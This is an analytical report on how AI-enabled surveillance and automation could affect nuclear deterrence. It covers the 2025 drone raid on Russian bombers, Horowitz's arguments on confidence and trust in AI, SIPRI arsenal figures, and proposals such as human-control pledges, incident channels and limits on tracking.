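Human pilots steered the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks. The SBU said that if a drone lost its signal, AI software would take over and complete the attack along a planned route. It is unclear how many drones relied on this. The attack therefore shows that cheap uncrewed weapons can reach bombers parked in the open, but not that AI can find hidden or moving nuclear forces, since the Ukrainians already knew where the bases were.

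Under its published nuclear doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons if an attack on military sites would disrupt its nuclear response. President Putin told Donald Trump that he would have to respond, and on the night of 5–6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine. The Russian defence ministry described the attack as a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". The attack was large but conventional, much like others during the war.

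Entanglement did not cause nuclear escalation in this case, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Most Russian strategic warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not threaten, so Russia's second-strike capability was secure. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed the raid with a disarming nuclear strike. Russian leaders might have judged the same losses differently if the United States had inflicted them, or if bombers had been their only means of nuclear retaliation.

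### Learning from crises that stay conventional

One crisis that ends without nuclear use is weak evidence about a small risk. Suppose a crisis like that of May 2025 has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming nuclear under one theory and a 5 per cent chance under another. If the two theories seem equally likely beforehand, one crisis without nuclear use raises the probability of the lower-risk theory to only about 51 per cent. Raising it to 75 per cent would take 24 such crises in a row.

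The drone attacks of May 2025 show that such attacks between nuclear powers do not inevitably lead to nuclear war, and the raid on the bombers shows the same for an attack on nuclear-capable aircraft. Neither case shows that a leader could safely repeat the attack.

How leaders behaved during a crisis can be more informative than how it ended, but the evidence often emerges slowly or remains in dispute. A year after the fighting in South Asia, *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) was still comparing the two countries' conflicting accounts. The public also does not know what alarmed American officials on 9 May. The Stimson Center suggests that they may have seen preparations to launch conventional missiles, or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A change in nuclear readiness would be much stronger evidence against the red-line model than the ceasefire is for it.

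## How states respond when they doubt their forces would survive

Analysts can count a rival's missiles and submarines in photographs, but they cannot see how well its software tracks mobile launchers. Boulanin therefore warns that a nuclear-armed state might adopt untested technology or change its nuclear doctrine simply because it believed a rival's AI could defeat its retaliation.

The rival then reacts to those changes. In the earlier example, state A could destroy 95 per cent of state B's warheads, so its threshold for pre-emption was 5 per cent. Suppose B sends its launchers out of their garrisons as a precaution, and A's estimate of the chance that B will attack rises from 2 to 6 per cent. A now has a reason to strike, unless the launchers have become so hard to find that A's threshold has risen above 6 per cent.

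### What each response restores and what it risks

| Response | Effect on retaliation | Added danger |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads | Raises N, but raises s only if the attacker runs short of weapons | The rival builds more in reply |
| More mobility | Raises s while the attacker cannot follow what moves | Theft, accidents, and movements that look like preparation for an attack |
| Launch on warning | Raises s towards 1 if the order goes out in time | Nuclear war through a false alarm |
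| Delegated authority | Raises c | A commander fires by mistake or without good reason |
| Automation | Raises c, or s if it keeps uncrewed carriers out of reach | An error that nobody is in a position to stop |

States with small arsenals are likely to respond to better surveillance by deploying more weapons in more places, according to *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence* (Sisson, 2021). Suppose state B has 100 single-warhead launchers. State A can track 95 per cent of them and has 150 weapons, each certain to destroy its target, so five launchers survive. If B doubles its force, A can track 190 launchers but hit only 150, and 50 survive. A can then buy 40 more weapons, which cuts the survivors to ten. B can now retaliate with twice as many launchers as it could at the start, but the share that survives, s, is back at 5 per cent, and so is A's threshold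 for pre-emption.

Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, doubts that extra missiles would help if concealment fails, because each one could become a target as soon as its owner deployed it. She was the chief American negotiator of New START, and thought concealment could fail for all the major nuclear powers in 20 to 25 years. Her forecast for submarines relies partly on quantum sensing, which looks less promising in the range calculations described earlier.

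Mobility protects more launchers if patrols are routine. Suppose a launcher on patrol has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and one in garrison has none. With 20 of 100 launchers on patrol, 16 survive on average, and with 50 on patrol, 40 do. If patrols are constant, a rival also sees no sudden dispersal in a crisis. But constant patrols wear out crews and vehicles, put nuclear weapons on public roads, and give the rival's software more examples to learn from.

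Launch on warning makes false alarms more dangerous. In the earlier warning example, if officers caught nine in ten false alarms, one reached the leader about every 270 years. If the leader launched in half of those cases under a launch-on-warning policy, an accidental nuclear attack would occur about every 550 years. The chance of at least one such attack in a century would be about 17 per cent, or 31 per cent if both rivals had the policy.

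Fast conventional warfare could make launch on warning and delegated launch authority more attractive, even to states whose missiles are well hidden. Horowitz notes that leaders may fear losing so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. But he adds that this effect is open to doubt because nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat under time pressure.

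Letting commanders launch without orders allows a state to retaliate even if it loses its leaders or communications. If 20 commanders have this authority, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 2 per cent. An automated system such as the Soviet Perimeter serves a similar purpose, but a single fault in it could affect the whole force.

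Some governments may accept these risks on purpose. Launch on warning and delegation raise p, the chance that a limited war turns nuclear. In the brinkmanship model, that danger can deter a stronger neighbour from invading, so a state that fears invasion more than accidents may not want to remove it.

### Horowitz's case that confidence brings caution

Horowitz argues that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that expects to lose most of its missiles or its leaders in the first minutes of an attack may accept a system that is faster but less reliable, while a state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from one. The argument has to cover command as well as weapons, since a state with safe submarines but poor communications could also be tempted to automate.

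He adds a three-stage life cycle in which trust in a technology first exceeds its real performance, then falls short of it, and finally matches it.

In the first stage, people check the technology too little. One of Horowitz's examples is from 2003, when operators of the American Patriot missile-defence system trusted its misidentification of friendly aircraft, with fatal results. In the second stage, the technology has improved but people distrust it, perhaps because of earlier accidents. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, which probably hurt their army's performance. Horowitz calls the third stage calibration.

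He considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Armed forces might trust immature warning software, or leaders might take chances in a crisis because they overrate their surveillance. In the second stage, officers might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. A little distrust can still be useful, because it makes officers check a system even when it works well.

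Horowitz sees the greatest risk when AI improves at a moderate pace, because there is enough enthusiasm to deploy a system but its safety problems remain. If progress is slower, armed forces will probably judge AI unready and not deploy it, while faster progress may allow developers to fix its faults before they cause an accident.

The two arguments imply that insecure states will adopt AI earliest, when people are most likely to trust it too much. But Horowitz describes the life cycle as notional, and notes that some technologies skip the hype and that accidents can set adoption back. People also need experience to learn how much to trust AI, and crews can gain it with maintenance or route-planning software but not with attack warning. A state has even less experience with its rival's tracking software, though that software may be why it doubts its own forces would survive.

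### Four nuclear states

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide in January 2026, including retired ones, and that 4,012 of them were deployed with missiles and aircraft. The country figures below are also SIPRI's, as reported in LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026) and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *핵전력 증강 속도 내는 북·중* (2026).

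| State | Total warheads | Deployed | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,042 | 1,770 | Deployed number unchanged over the year |
| Russia | 5,420 | 1,796 | Deployed number up for the fourth year in a row |
| China | 620 | 34 | Up from 600, of which 24 were deployed |
| North Korea | About 60 | Unknown | Up from about 50 |

The measures a government chooses are better evidence of its worries than a rise in its warhead total. It may want more warheads because better surveillance lowers s or because missile defences lower d. Weapons that evade missile defences suggest a concern with d, decoys, patrols and submarines suggest a concern with s, and delegated launch authority suggests a concern with c.

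The United States mostly fits Horowitz's argument. It keeps much of its force at sea, and he thinks confidence in that force may explain why senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks. Yet two Americans, Lowther and McGiffin, have proposed automated retaliation. The United States also keeps warheads on high alert despite its confidence. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert worldwide, nearly all of them Russian or American.

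Russia is harder to explain because it has the largest nuclear arsenal but is also developing Poseidon, an autonomous torpedo. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its conventional inferiority, which may make it depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but it risks making it impossible to refute the theory that states take risks with AI when they doubt their forces would survive, because almost any state that takes such risks can be said to lack confidence in something.

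President Putin presented Poseidon and other new weapons in 2018 as a response to American missile defences, after the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists missile defences, precise conventional weapons and attack drones among the dangers Russia wants to deter. It also allows a nuclear response once Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way. Poseidon fits a concern with missile defences better than a fear of AI-assisted tracking.

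Russian specialists also define stability in a way that makes an American technological lead look threatening in itself. Cai's *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* cites the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin, among others, for a narrow definition under which the two sides' strategic forces are roughly equal and neither seeks a lasting advantage. By that standard, a large American lead in surveillance would be destabilising even if Washington never considered a first strike.

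**China**'s position is closer to the one Horowitz has in mind. Cai, a scholar at Fudan University, argues that AI-assisted sensors and target recognition could seriously weaken the survivability of nuclear forces. She expects this to affect China and Russia more than the United States because they rely mainly on mobile missiles. Like Putin, she also blames the American withdrawal from the missile-defence treaty. She accepts that greater transparency could improve trust, but thinks governments often pursue technology from "extreme panic about being overtaken by an adversary" without asking whether it works.

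According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, SIPRI believes China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields in the north of the country. This is China's most visible response, but it does not look like an answer to better tracking. Better recognition software hardly helps an attacker against silos, but destroying them takes many warheads. Assigning two to each of 300 silos would use 600, or about a third of the deployed American total. Missile defence and more accurate missiles could explain this build-up without AI, although Sisson sees China's larger, more dispersed arsenal and its submarines as the kind of response that better surveillance encourages.

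China's silos would also suit launch on warning. But SIPRI counts only 34 Chinese warheads as deployed, so most of the silo missiles apparently carry no warheads in peacetime, and China would have to install them before launching. China has also endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. If its practice matches its statements, China is more cautious than Horowitz's argument would suggest for a state that doubts its forces would survive.

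North Korea has the strongest reason to doubt its forces would survive, because its arsenal is small and South Korea plans preemptive strikes against it under a strategy called Kill Chain. A North Korean law adopted in 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. This is close to what Horowitz predicts for a vulnerable state, but the law does not specify whether a computer or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

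North Korea is also building more warheads. Dziennik.pl's *Trwa światowy wyścig po broń jądrową. Ten raport otwiera oczy* (2026) reports that SIPRI thinks the country has material for at least 30 more. Kyunghyang Shinmun gives a figure of at least 90, which may include the 60 existing warheads. LB.ua reports that South Korea estimates 80 to 120 warheads.

Pakistan, which Horowitz also expects to be tempted by automation, shows how strong conventional pressure can be. According to a SIPRI assessment reported in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026), Indian strikes in May 2025 hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. The bases were at fixed locations, so India did not need AI to find them.

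These cases don't show whether low confidence in their forces' survival leads states to adopt AI. Horowitz also suggests that autocratic leaders may favour AI because they distrust their own soldiers and want a launch to depend on fewer people. Russia, China and North Korea are all autocracies with reasons to worry about American power, so the two explanations mostly predict the same behaviour. A better test would need a democracy with a vulnerable force or an autocracy with a very secure one, and reliable information about the software each uses.

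### Pledges of human control

Governments have so far concentrated on keeping people in charge of nuclear launches.

| Measure | What it would change | Can rivals check it? |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French commitment, 2022 | Keeps people in nuclear decisions and in the steps that inform them | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Brings China into a narrower pledge about the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
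| US defence law, December 2024 | Makes it national policy that AI should not weaken human control of nuclear use | Congress can, but rivals cannot |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Puts political pressure on nuclear states without binding them | No |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Extends human involvement to major military operations | Not as announced |

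These measures differ in scope. In its 2022 policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, which could include attack warning. The Biden–Xi statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have gone further than the later law by denying money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

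The 2026 understanding is broader but vaguer. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to cooperate in keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice.

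Any of these pledges would be difficult to verify, because an inspector who saw an officer at a launch console could not tell whether the officer was free to reject the computer's advice. States with insecure forces are the most likely to automate, but Horowitz also warns that they may refuse such a pledge because they see automatic retaliation as protection against a strike on their leaders.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions can prevent a computer from starting a war by itself, but even if every state complies, it does not limit reconnaissance or remove a leader's reasons for starting a war. Suppose A uses machine learning to find B's launchers, and the share that would survive a first strike falls from 90 to 5 per cent. A's threshold for pre-emption also falls. A has still kept its promise if its analysts review the software's results and only its president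 can order a strike. B can respond by adopting launch on warning or delegating launch authority to its commanders without breaking its own promise, because people still make the decisions.

### Sharing information about incidents

Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement covers accidents rather than launch decisions. Governments would notify each other about autonomous systems they deploy and share information after an incident. He says it would work best in peacetime because outsiders cannot see how autonomous a system is, and a government may struggle to show that a software failure was an accident. States might also withhold information that could help a rival improve its systems.

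In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. One side could use the channel to explain why a drone had behaved strangely. The other could check that explanation against its own tracking data, but would learn little about its rival's software.

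These measures would mainly lower p and would not change s. Under the red-line model, if clashes became safer, they could also become more frequent, though fewer accidents would still help in crises that neither side sought.

### Limits on tracking and targeting

Gottemoeller's proposals deal more directly with survivability. Nuclear powers could declare each other's retaliatory forces a sanctuary and promise not to target them. They could make those forces more predictable by exchanging information and improving secure communication between leaders. They could also place verifiable limits on certain technologies and weapons.

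Gottemoeller thinks the major powers might agree to this because they will all lose concealment at about the same time and so share an interest. But equal exposure would not be stable in itself. If each side could destroy 95 per cent of the other's force, both would have a 5 per cent threshold for pre-emption. She recognises this danger, since she expects exposed forces to stand on high alert. The major powers may also lose concealment at different times. She acknowledges that one country could gain a temporary lead, and North Korea is unlikely to match American sensors at all.

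Nobody could verify a promise not to target certain missiles, because a commander can change a target list quickly and secretly. Limits on the number of weapons are easier to check. Suppose A can track 95 of B's 100 launchers but needs three warheads to destroy each one. If an agreement limited A to 150 warheads, A could destroy only 50 launchers, and half of B's force would survive. A could get round the limit by using conventional missiles unless the agreement counted them too.

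Since New START ended, states have tended to move away from such agreements, and some governments are becoming more secretive. Britain no longer publishes data on its nuclear deployments, according to LB.ua. Dziennik.pl reports that President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size.

Sisson calls for agreed limits on how states use surveillance and a ban on physical and cyber attacks on nuclear command systems. Rivals could see a missile strike on a command centre, but they might not discover a cyber intrusion or know who was behind it. A ban on using software to search for launchers would be even harder to enforce, because an analyst could run the same program on ordinary satellite images without anyone outside noticing.

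Limits on the vehicles and satellites that carry sensors would be easier to verify. For example, rivals could agree to keep attack submarines and underwater drones out of certain patrol areas, and the owner of the missile submarines could check this with its own coastal sensors. But the agreement would reveal roughly where the missile submarines patrol. If it collapsed in a crisis, submarines that stayed in the protected area would be easier to find than they were before the agreement.

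Radar satellites are easy to count, but governments and companies also use them to monitor ice, ships and floods. They help verify arms agreements too. Past treaties banned interference with satellites used for verification, and Gottemoeller suggests extending the ban to cover newer sensors. This would make a limit on missiles easier to check, but it would also protect satellites that can search for mobile launchers.

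The country with the best sensors has the least to gain from limiting them. After the September summit, Trump said he did not want to open up American AI to China because the United States was "leading by a lot".
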